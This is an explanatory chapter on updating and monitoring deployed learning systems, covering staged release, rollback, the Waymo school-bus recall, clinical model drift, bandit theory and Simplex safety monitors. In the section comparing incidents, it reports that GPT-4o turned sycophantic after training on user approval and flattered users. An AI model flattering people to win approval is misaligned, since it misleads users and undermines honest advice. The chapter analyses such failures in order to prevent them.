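One way to limit the damage from a bad update is *shadow running*, in which the new version receives the same live cases as the current one, but the operator acts only on the current version's output. Staff compare the two outputs and investigate the differences. The benefits office in the earlier example could run a new model this way for a month. If the new model selected 2,000 claims for a team that can review 500, staff would find out before any household received a letter.

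Shadow running shows what a new version would decide, but often not whether the decision would be right. The office would still have no review results for claims that only the new model selected. A chatbot running in shadow writes replies that no user reads, so the test cannot show how users would respond. Shadow running on customers' machines would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crashes either, because reading the faulty pattern was enough to crash a machine. CrowdStrike would have needed separate test machines that received copies of real activity.

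*Staged release* puts the new version into real use, but only for a small group at first. CrowdStrike's new procedure for rapid content works as follows:

1. Staff send the update to a small set of machines, called a canary group.
2. If it passes there, they extend it to a wider group, or ring.
3. They wait for a set period, the bake-in time, while collecting data on crashes, false alarms and performance.
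4. They extend the update to the next ring if the data look normal, and roll it back if they do not.

If an operator has a million machines and updates 1% of them first, an update that crashes every machine will crash only 10,000, provided that the operator waits long enough to notice before updating the rest. This wait delays protection, especially for the last group, and rapid updates exist because attackers change their methods quickly.

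A small group is much worse at revealing rare harms. If an update harms one machine in 50,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among the first 10,000 is

1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000 ≈ 18%.

The operator would need about 150,000 machines in the group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even then, a single case may look like an ordinary fault. A short waiting period can also miss slow harms, however large the group. If a household takes three months to appeal against a wrong decision, the operator will not learn of it in two days. The group can also be unrepresentative, especially if it consists of staff or volunteers.

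The operator must also measure the right thing. OpenAI had tried its update on a small number of users, and their ratings encouraged the company to go ahead. A statistical test for updates has the same weakness if it uses the wrong measure.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version after an update has done harm. The operator keeps that version and its settings ready, decides in advance which results will trigger a return, switches back, and confirms that the old version still works with current data. OpenAI's rollback took about a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

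Rolling back a system does not reverse what it has already done, such as sending a debt notice or causing a company to buy a house at too high a price. If the system learns online, its operator must also remove or correct the data it collected during the failure. Otherwise it may learn the same thing again.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped while its signals are on.

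Waymo traced the behaviour to one of its own updates. It reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had features to stop cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as an obstruction to a school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

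The August release did not reach most cars until mid-September, and the first violation that Waymo later linked to the fault occurred on 22 September. The dates suggest that a smaller number of cars ran the software in the intervening weeks, but if so, this early use did not reveal the problem. In October, engineers investigated why more cars were passing school buses and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known violation. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

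Waymo decided on a formal recall in December. By then all 3,067 affected vehicles had the new software, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. The update was meant to make the cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way for other vehicles.

Violations continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 in a November letter to Waymo, and said that five occurred after the company assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the correction, but that cannot explain the cases in January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had recorded 23 violations by the end of that month. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of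 the Atlanta cases came before 20 August, the August release cannot have been the only cause.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one of the January cases in detail. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

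This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stopped, then started moving again because of a person's wrong answer. A correction to the software's priorities could work as intended and still not prevent this kind of failure.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were using the buses. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). A pause would have limited the risk without new software while engineers looked for the remaining causes.

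Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week and did so more safely than human drivers. He added that human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. Human drivers also meet far more school buses, so the totals do not establish which group drives more safely without the number of encounters for each.

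As of November 2026, the federal investigations remain open. NHTSA has closed the preliminary evaluation it began in October 2025, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, and on 9 November 2026 it announced a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and why incidents continued. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

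Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

### Which failures came from learning

One way to sort the incidents is to ask whether the same failure could have happened with rules that people wrote by hand.

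| Incident | Main cause | Time to detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wrong learning signal; release tests missed the effect | About three days from the start of release | Full rollback about two days later |
| Zillow Offers | Changed environment, according to the company; overridden prices, according to investors | Uncertain, since the two sides date the problem differently | Closure over several quarters |
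| CrowdStrike | Faulty release process | Within 78 minutes | Withdrawal after 78 minutes; about ten days to restore most machines |
| Waymo | Faulty release, followed by an incomplete correction | About a month from release to the first known case | Correction installed by 17 November 2025; violations continued |

CrowdStrike's failure involved handwritten patterns. Waymo's recall report does not specify whether its new prediction method was learned from data, but the fault came from how that method interacted with an existing feature. Two handwritten rules, one to wait for school buses and one to keep out of their way, could conflict in the same way. A house buyer with a fixed pricing formula could also lose money when the market changes direction.

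GPT-4o is the clearest case of a failure that came from learning. Training on what users rewarded was enough to produce flattery, without anyone at OpenAI writing a rule in favour of it. The release process also failed. A test for sycophancy, or a rule that let testers delay a release if they had concerns, could have stopped the model from reaching the public, even with the wrong training signal in place.

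## Measurements over time of models left unchanged and models retrained

Researchers study how models usually perform over time by running a test called a replay on stored records. They train a model on the early years of the records and score its predictions on the later years, either leaving the model unchanged or retraining it on a schedule.

### Emergency patients in Perth

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed eight years of visits to one hospital emergency department in Perth, Australia. At triage, when a nurse first assesses how urgent a case is, their models predict whether the patient will be admitted. The inputs include age, main complaint, triage category, time since the last hospital stay and words from the nurse's notes.

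Researchers trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They left one version unchanged and retrained two others, one every half-year and one every quarter, each time using all the data since 2016.

They measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the share of correctly ordered pairs, as in the benefits office example. An AUROC of 0.875 means that in seven out of eight pairs, the admitted patient scores higher than the one who went home.

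The bed error is closer to what a hospital needs to know. To calculate it, Williams and colleagues forecast each day's admissions by adding up the predicted probabilities for all the patients who arrived that day, then averaged the difference between the forecast and the actual number over each quarter. They also calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

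| Model and period | AUROC | Average daily bed error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2016–2017 (training) | 0.860 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Locked, 2018–2023 | 0.875 | 7.42 | 0.047 |
| Retrained half-yearly, 2018–2023 | 0.893 | 4.02 | 0.026 |
| Retrained quarterly, 2018–2023 | 0.892 | 4.48 | 0.028 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retrained models. The table follows its results section.)

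The locked model still ranked patients well, but its bed forecasts became much worse. This can happen because AUROC, the measure of ranking, depends only on the order of the scores. The department saw about 208 patients a day in the test period, so if every patient's predicted probability is 3.6 percentage points too high, the order stays the same but the forecast is about 7.5 beds too high.

The starting figure of 0.04 makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, partly because it comes from the period that supplied the training data. Errors in opposite directions must also cancel out in this figure, because with about 180 patients a day, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated forecast miss by about four beds on a typical day. The rise to 7.42 therefore reflects a persistent bias, and the typical miss on a single day could be larger.

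The locked model's bed error ranged from 0.47 in its best quarter to 13.1 in its worst. Performance was worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. But the mix of recorded complaints differed strongly from that in the training data in all but one quarter, so the pandemic was not the only source of drift.

Quarterly retraining had no measurable advantage over half-yearly retraining. Williams and colleagues estimated that the extra retraining changed the bed error by −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.46. The two versions had the same training data in the first and third quarters of each year, and in the second and fourth the quarterly version had only one extra quarter of data. By the end of 2020, the training set held about 359,000 visits, and each new quarter added about 5%.

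Keeping all the old data may also explain why the bed error of both retrained versions rose over the six years. A recent change in which patients arrive, or which ones doctors admit, has little influence on a model trained mostly on earlier patients. Williams and colleagues suggest testing shorter training windows.

Frequent retraining helped more in a children's emergency department. According to *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), a locked model's bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, and its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. With weekly retraining, the bed error fell from 2.47 to 1.78 over the same years. Weekly retraining had a significantly lower bed error than every other schedule except fortnightly and monthly retraining. So a hospital would have to test schedules on its own data, but it might not need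 the most frequent one.

### Earlier evidence on ranking and calibration

Older models had shown the same split between ranking and calibration. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe models of kidney injury trained on US veterans' hospital records from 2003. Over the following nine years, discrimination stayed fairly stable, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

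They also describe EuroSCORE, a formula that uses patients' features to predict deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the link between those features and mortality had changed.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested whether such findings hold across hospitals and conditions. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre. The records covered about 370,000 hospital stays. They then tested the models, without updating them, on patients from 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the heart centre.

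None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre, but not for kidney injury. At the community hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, although 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both 2018 and 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think alerts probably increased because longer patient records gave the model more observations. At the heart centre, the alert rate stayed near 13%.

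They nevertheless concluded that the models had not become less useful, because a measure called net benefit did not change significantly. It is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of patients and t the risk threshold for an alert. The community hospital's sepsis threshold was 2.67%, so one correct alert counts as much as about 36 false ones. False alerts there rose by about five percentage points, or 49 per 1,000 patients, which costs only as much net benefit as missing 1.3 cases. That weighting is reasonable if a false alert costs a nurse a few seconds. It is less reasonable if staff start to ignore alerts.

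### What the 91% figure means

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. They applied four kinds of model to each of 32 datasets, which covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 US stocks, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, and temperature and humidity in Basel.

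In thousands of trials, researchers trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date and tested it some time later. They then divided its mean squared error at the later date by its error at the time of training. A ratio above 1 means the model has become less accurate.

The result does not mean that 91% of models in use fail. The 32 datasets are not independent tests, because 26 of them come from airports, which share weather and holidays, or stocks, which share market movements. The percentage also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost. In one analysis, Vela and colleagues counted a model as accurate until its mean squared error had doubled, a rise of about 41% in its typical error. An increase of that size could be expensive when forecasting a stock price but trivial when forecasting tomorrow's temperature.

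A locked model's expected error depends only on the model and P(X, Y), the joint distribution of features and outcomes, so it can change only if that distribution does. Vela and colleagues, who chose datasets without abrupt changes, argue that ageing is separate from drift. That goes too far if drift includes any change in P(X, Y). Their results show that models differ in how sensitive they are to the same drift. On one set of weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network began to degrade after about one year.

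Later work in specific settings has found that the loss from leaving a model unchanged can be small. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate model on each year of data from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 for the oldest model and 0.878 for the newest. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUROC, 0.881, so newer data did not always help.

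### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of abrupt drift in a model that hospitals were already using. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used US patient-record system, alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

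Three weeks before that case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned surgery and healthier patients stayed away. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the number of daily alerts would have remained at 953 and the share would have risen to only 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as sicker.

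Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so their study is evidence of a heavier workload rather than lower accuracy. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. There was no comparable surge in the later German study. Alerts at its community hospital increased during the pandemic, but the rise had begun before it.

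### Four sizes of repair

If a model still ranks cases well, its operators may not need to retrain it. Many risk models use logistic regression, which calculates a probability p from features x₁ to xₖ as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ.

The coefficients β are the weights on the features, and the intercept α sets the overall level of risk. Operators can choose among four repairs, from the smallest to the largest:

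1. **Shift the intercept.** They add a constant to α, which raises or lowers everyone's risk.
2. **Rescale.** They also multiply the whole formula by a constant, which spreads the predictions out or draws them together.
3. **Re-estimate the coefficients.** They keep the same features but fit new weights.
4. **Rebuild.** They add or remove features, or choose a different kind of model.

To shift the intercept or rescale the scores, staff need only fit a small regression to recent cases, with the old formula's result as the only input. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* sets out the calculation. Neither repair changes the order of the scores, as long as the multiplier is positive.

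*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* reports three repairs to a risk model for lung surgery patients in China. Shifting the intercept from −2.465 to −3.119 nearly halved the predicted odds of a complication, lowering a predicted risk of 20% to about 11.5%. Rescaling multiplied every coefficient by about 1.34. Re-estimation changed the coefficients much more, and open chest surgery went from raising the predicted risk to lowering it. All three repairs gave adequate calibration, but even re-estimation raised the AUROC only from 0.694 to 0.703.

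The smallest repair is enough when everyone's risk has moved in the same direction and by a similar factor. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of blood tests for cancer, recommends re-estimating coefficients when the links between features and outcomes have changed substantially, and adding features when new information is available. The developers of QRISK, a British model of heart disease risk, have done both. They update it yearly and added features when they turned QRISK2 into QRISK3, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

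Larger changes to a model need more data. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared ways to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They trained it on US patients from 2007 to 2009 and updated it on patients from 2010 to 2015, when mortality was lower. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

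Schnellinger and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Leaving the model unchanged gave 0.118, and shifting the intercept every quarter gave 0.113. Re-estimating all 15 parameters every quarter gave 0.118 again, and the AUROC fell from 0.603 to 0.570. With only about four deaths per parameter, the new coefficients mostly reflected chance. When the researchers waited for two years of data before each re-estimation, the Brier score improved to 0.114 and the AUROC returned to 0.601.

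Simple updates also did well during the pandemic. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, shifting only the intercept of a COVID-19 survival model worked almost as well as shifting the intercept and rescaling the model. But even a small update can do harm if nothing has changed. In a simulation with a constant rate of events, reported in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone. Developers could identify and reject such an update by testing it before release.

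Software can apply small repairs automatically, but Davis and colleagues point out that revising a model or adding features still needs people. A small automatic repair can also help one group at another's expense. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, but the true risk has fallen to 6% for the 80% of patients in the majority and stayed at 10% for the rest. Lowering every prediction to the new overall rate of 6.8% cuts the error for the majority from 4 percentage points to 0.8, but underestimates the minority's risk by 3.2 points.

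Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used data on 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia. Software then monitored the models' calibration over ten years, and recalibrated the death model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. The updates sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gaps in performance between Black and White patients or between women and men, which an operator monitoring only the overall figures would miss.

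### What a replay leaves out

Past data cannot show what using a model would have changed. If the Perth hospital had used the forecasts to free up beds, doctors might have admitted some patients they would otherwise have sent home. The next version of the model would then have learned from those admissions. The hospital at least records whether it admits each patient, whereas a benefits office has no results for the claims it never reviewed.

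A replay can also give a model information too early. Schnellinger and colleagues updated their model with patients who had transplants in one quarter and tested it on patients from the next. But the outcome was one-year survival, which a real transplant programme would not yet have known for the earlier patients. Their comparison of repairs is still informative, but in practice quarterly updates would have to use older data.

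### Online updates to a frozen language model

Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, avoided both problems in a replay of online learning. Their system predicts whether an automated software build or test job will succeed, fail, be cancelled or end in some other way. In the replay, the system received each job's result only after the job's recorded completion time, and its predictions could not affect the jobs because they had already run.

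The system adds a layer of 12,288 adjustable numbers to a small language model whose parameters are frozen. Zou and Donz first trained this layer on 2,678 jobs from two open-source projects, NumPy and pandas. They then replayed 3,321 other jobs through two versions of the system. One kept updating the layer as results arrived, while the other left it as first trained. Both versions could look up a few completed jobs, so the comparison isolates the effect of updating the layer.

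The loss was half the Brier score for four outcomes, which runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for complete confidence in a wrong one. The version without updates scored 0.1274. Online updates raised the loss to 0.1808, with an increase in all three training runs. When Zou and Donz scrambled the results used for updating, the loss rose to 0.3305. The system was therefore learning something from the real results, but its predictions were still worse than those of the version without updates.

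The first update on the pandas jobs used eight jobs, all with the outcome "other". A successful update should at least improve predictions for those eight jobs, but this one made them worse in all three runs, probably because it moved the parameters too far. The eight jobs were also unrepresentative of the jobs that followed. Of the next 37 to start, 24 succeeded and 13 were cancelled.

Making each update a tenth as large did not solve the problem. In two of the three runs, the smaller updates improved predictions for the first eight jobs. But over a test of 736 jobs, the average loss was 0.3204 with the smaller updates, 0.2967 with the original ones, and 0.2097 with none. An update can thus fit the latest results better and still make later predictions worse.

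Over the full replay, the updates improved predictions for pandas jobs that failed or were cancelled, but worsened them for the far more common jobs that succeeded. The results come from one language model and two software projects, and they cover only one version of NumPy's code. The size of the loss depends on how the projects are weighted, but the version with updates did worse under all three weightings that Zou and Donz tried.

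A much simpler system had the lowest loss, 0.1024. It combines four predictors, including one that repeats the last result of the same kind of job, and gives more weight to those that have been accurate so far. This system also learns online, so the replay is evidence against one way of updating a language model rather than against online learning in general.

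## Mathematical limits on learning while deciding

A replay measures how one method performed on one set of records. Mathematical results can establish a minimum loss that no method can avoid, or what one method will achieve on any data, but only under stated assumptions. The results below deal with how much past data to use, how much to risk on trials, which individual decisions to forbid and how many errors to allow. Some of their assumptions fail in benefits, medicine and credit.

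### Memory against drift

Suppose the benefits office wants to know what share of a certain kind of claim contains an error, and averages the results of its last n reviews. If the true share moves steadily by d with each review, the average will be wrong for two reasons. One is chance, which adds at most 0.25/n to the squared error of a yes/no rate. The other is age. The typical review in the average is about n/2 reviews old, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by about dn/2. Together,

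squared error ≈ 0.25/n + (dn)²/4.

A longer memory reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when n is the cube root of 1/(2d²). For d = 0.001, a drift of a tenth of a percentage point per case, the best memory is about 79 cases. For d = 0.0001, it is about 368. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the formula) in percentage points.

| Cases remembered | No drift | d = 0.0001 | d = 0.001 |
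|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| 368 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 18.6 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

Neither a long nor a short memory is safe in general. A memory of 800 cases gives the office the best estimate if the rate stays constant, but a useless one if the rate moves quickly. The office does not know d in advance and would have to estimate it from the same noisy reviews. The formula also assumes that the rate moves steadily in one direction. After a sudden reform, a memory of 368 cases still includes some from before the reform until 368 new reviews have closed.

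Late results increase the error. The office reviews 500 claims a month, so a drift of one percentage point a month means d = 0.00002. With immediate results, the best memory is about 1,080 reviews, and the typical error is 1.9 points. But if each review takes three months, the newest result is 1,500 reviews old, and the typical error rises to 4.4 points. Shortening the memory cannot bring the error below 3 points, because the rate has moved that much since the office selected its most recent finished case.

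### Regret against a fixed or a moving reference

Choosing well is harder than estimating, because a choice also determines what the learner sees next. Mathematicians study this as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, a learner picks one of K options and sees only that option's reward.

When conditions change, a learner's regret, the reward it loses relative to a reference, depends heavily on which reference is used. Suppose the office carries out 10,000 reviews, selecting claims by rule A or rule B. Rule A finds errors in 20% of the first 5,000 reviews and, after a reform, in 8% of the rest. Rule B finds them in 10% throughout. The best fixed choice is A, which finds 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 errors. A moving reference that switches from A to B at the reform finds 1,500. An office that always used A would therefore have no regret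 against the fixed reference and a regret of 100 errors against the moving one.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, use the moving reference. They cap the total amount of drift with a *variation budget*, V. For each round they take the largest change in any option's expected reward, and they require these changes to add up to no more than V over T rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner sees each one before it chooses again. They prove that the smallest regret any learner can guarantee is of the order of

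(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

leaving out constants and a factor that depends on the logarithm of K.

With two options and V = 0.5, the first factor is 1. The formula then gives 100 for 1,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and 10,000 for a million rounds, or 0.01 per round. Multiplying the number of rounds by 1,000 therefore reduces the per-round figure only by a factor of 10. If rewards never changed, the total for a million rounds would be about √T, or 1,000.

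The proof assumes an opponent who sets the rewards to be as confusing as possible. Suppose the opponent divides a million rounds into 100 blocks of 10,000. At the start of each block, the opponent randomly picks one of two options to have an average reward of 0.51, and the other gets 0.50. A learner that tried each option 5,000 times would estimate the difference with a chance error of about 0.01, as large as the difference itself, so the block would end before the learner could tell the options apart. The learner can lose reward on the order of 100 per block, or 10,000 in all, although the total variation is only about 1.

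If drift continues at a constant pace, V grows in proportion to T and the loss per round stops shrinking. With two options whose expected rewards can move by 0.0005 per round, the formula gives a loss of 0.1 per round, however long the learner runs.

Besbes and colleagues also give a method, Rexp3, that comes close to the limit. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a set number of rounds, discards everything it has learned and starts again. With two options and a million rounds, the recommended interval between restarts is about 11,000 rounds for V = 1 and about 2,800 for V = 8. As with the window of past reviews, the operator needs to know the amount of drift to choose the right interval. In simulations with two options and V = 3, regret grew roughly as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted exponent of two-thirds.

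The result is about the worst case. A hospital whose winter admissions rise every year can anticipate the changes, and could do better than the formula suggests.

### The price of safe exploration

A learner that observes only the results of its own choices has to try some options that may be worse than the one it has already tested. Researchers call this *exploration*, and the 50 random reviews in the benefits office are an example. Standard bandit algorithms explore most at the beginning, when they have the least data, and can lose a lot before they improve.

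Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, limit these losses by comparing the learner with a baseline policy, the existing way of deciding. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its web page but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t,

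where μ(s) is the expected reward of the option it chose in round s, μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward per round, and α is the share it may lose. Later gains cannot make up for an earlier breach.

Suppose the baseline is certain to earn 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each baseline decision earns 0.05 more than required, and the learner can save this surplus. A trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45 of the saved surplus, so the learner needs nine baseline decisions to offset it. The ten decisions together earn 4.5, which is 90% of the 5 that the baseline would have earned.

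A trial with a reward of 0.4 needs only one baseline decision to offset it, and one with a reward of 0.45 or more needs none. But the reward is unknown in advance, so at first the learner has to treat every trial as the worst case. With α = 0.01, each worst-case trial would need 99 baseline decisions.

The algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, Conservative UCB, repeats three steps:

1. It calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each option from the results so far, and picks the option whose range reaches highest.
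2. It works out how much surplus would remain if every option it has tried, and the one it is about to try, were as bad as its range allows.
3. It tries the option if the surplus would not be negative, and otherwise uses the baseline.

With high probability, this algorithm satisfies the constraint in every round and has a regret, against the best fixed option, of at most the order of

√(T · K · L) + K · L / (α · μ₀),

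where K is now the number of alternatives to the baseline and L is a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. The first term is the usual cost of learning, which an unconstrained algorithm would also pay. The second is the price of safety. It hardly grows with time, but it doubles if the operator halves the permitted loss.

For four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, and leaving out constants and L, the second term is 80, while the first is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million. Tightening α to 0.01 raises the second term to 800. Including L would increase the second term by a larger factor than the first, so over short periods the safety requirement adds more loss than these figures suggest.

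A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the surplus could cover any later loss, and only then start learning. This multiplies the usual loss from learning by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example, instead of adding a separate loss. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even one that must satisfy the constraint only at the end.

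When the alternatives' rewards can change arbitrarily, the best guarantee that Wu and colleagues found is weaker because it replaces 1/(αμ₀) with its square, so a value of 20 becomes 400. They leave open whether this is unavoidable. They also still assume that the baseline's own reward stays constant.

The constraint applies to expected rewards, so a run of bad luck does not count as a breach. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies a stricter version to the rewards the learner actually receives, for uses such as health care and investment where losses beyond the limit are unacceptable. Both versions still add up rewards over everyone, so a surplus from decisions about some people can offset harm to others, who gain nothing from it. In the example above, 9,000 baseline decisions build up a surplus of 450, enough to offset 1,000 decisions in a row that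 earn nothing. A sensible learner would abandon a failing option long before that, but the constraint would allow it to continue.

### Checks on single actions

A different kind of limit applies to each decision separately. The learner proposes an action, and a checker checks whether it is in a set of permitted actions. If it is not, the system carries out a safe fallback instead.

Engineers have long used this arrangement, called the *Simplex architecture*, in machines. It combines a capable controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that can handle dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they were running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems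 with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that its purpose is to limit the learned controller's authority, not to verify that controller.

The braking example that Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) give in *Neural Simplex Architecture* illustrates how the check works. The fallback for a vehicle is to brake as hard as possible. From speed v, with maximum deceleration a, it stops within

v²/(2a).

A state is *recoverable* if this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The monitor permits an action only if the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state one time step later.

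Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and is 12 metres from a wall. It needs 10 metres to stop. If the learner proposes to hold that speed for a tenth of a second, the vehicle will be 11 metres from the wall and still need 10 to stop, so the monitor permits it. If the learner proposes to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared for the same time, the vehicle will be 10.98 metres from the wall and need 11.03 to stop. The monitor rejects this and applies the brakes.

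The safety proof is by induction over time steps. From any recoverable state, every permitted action leads to another recoverable state, and so does the fallback. A vehicle that starts in a recoverable state therefore never reaches the wall, whatever actions the learner proposes.

But the proof depends on the permitted set. On a wet road, the same vehicle might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 12.5 metres to stop. The monitor, still using the figure for a dry road, would let it continue at 12 metres from the wall, when it was already too close to stop. This could happen even if the learner and the monitor's software were both working perfectly. Drift can make a fixed safety check out of date, just as it can a fixed rule.

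*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system whose set of permitted actions changes with conditions. The system controls a simulated car merging onto a motorway. It estimates how dense and aggressive the traffic is and how noisy the sensors are, predicts how these will change, and adjusts the required gaps between cars. It tightens the limits further if conditions seem likely to change faster than the learner can adapt. It also divides the remaining risk allowance among the remaining decisions. In the simplest version, an allowance of 10 over 100 decisions permits 0.1 per decision. If the car uses half the allowance in the first 20 decisions, the limit falls to 5/80, or about 0.06.

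| Version | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive limits | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits achieved 98% of the reduction in violations. Adaptive limits removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by a further 8%. The test favoured adaptation because the system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them.

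Tomashevskiy proves that the car's action will be in the permitted set if the set contains at least one action and the software applies the check correctly, which is true almost by definition. Whether actions in the set are safe depends on his other assumptions, including that the system estimates conditions accurately and that conditions do not change too abruptly.

In the usual design, engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one version, in which the system can always return to the last safe path it calculated.

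Braking usually makes a vehicle safer, but a benefits office has no equivalent action, because stopping a payment can harm a household and continuing it can create a debt. Sending the case to an officer is a reasonable fallback if the officer has the time and information to decide it properly. The set of permitted actions can also include the error it is meant to prevent. If Robodebt's designers had added a checker that allowed any debt supported by tax records, it would have approved the averaged debts.

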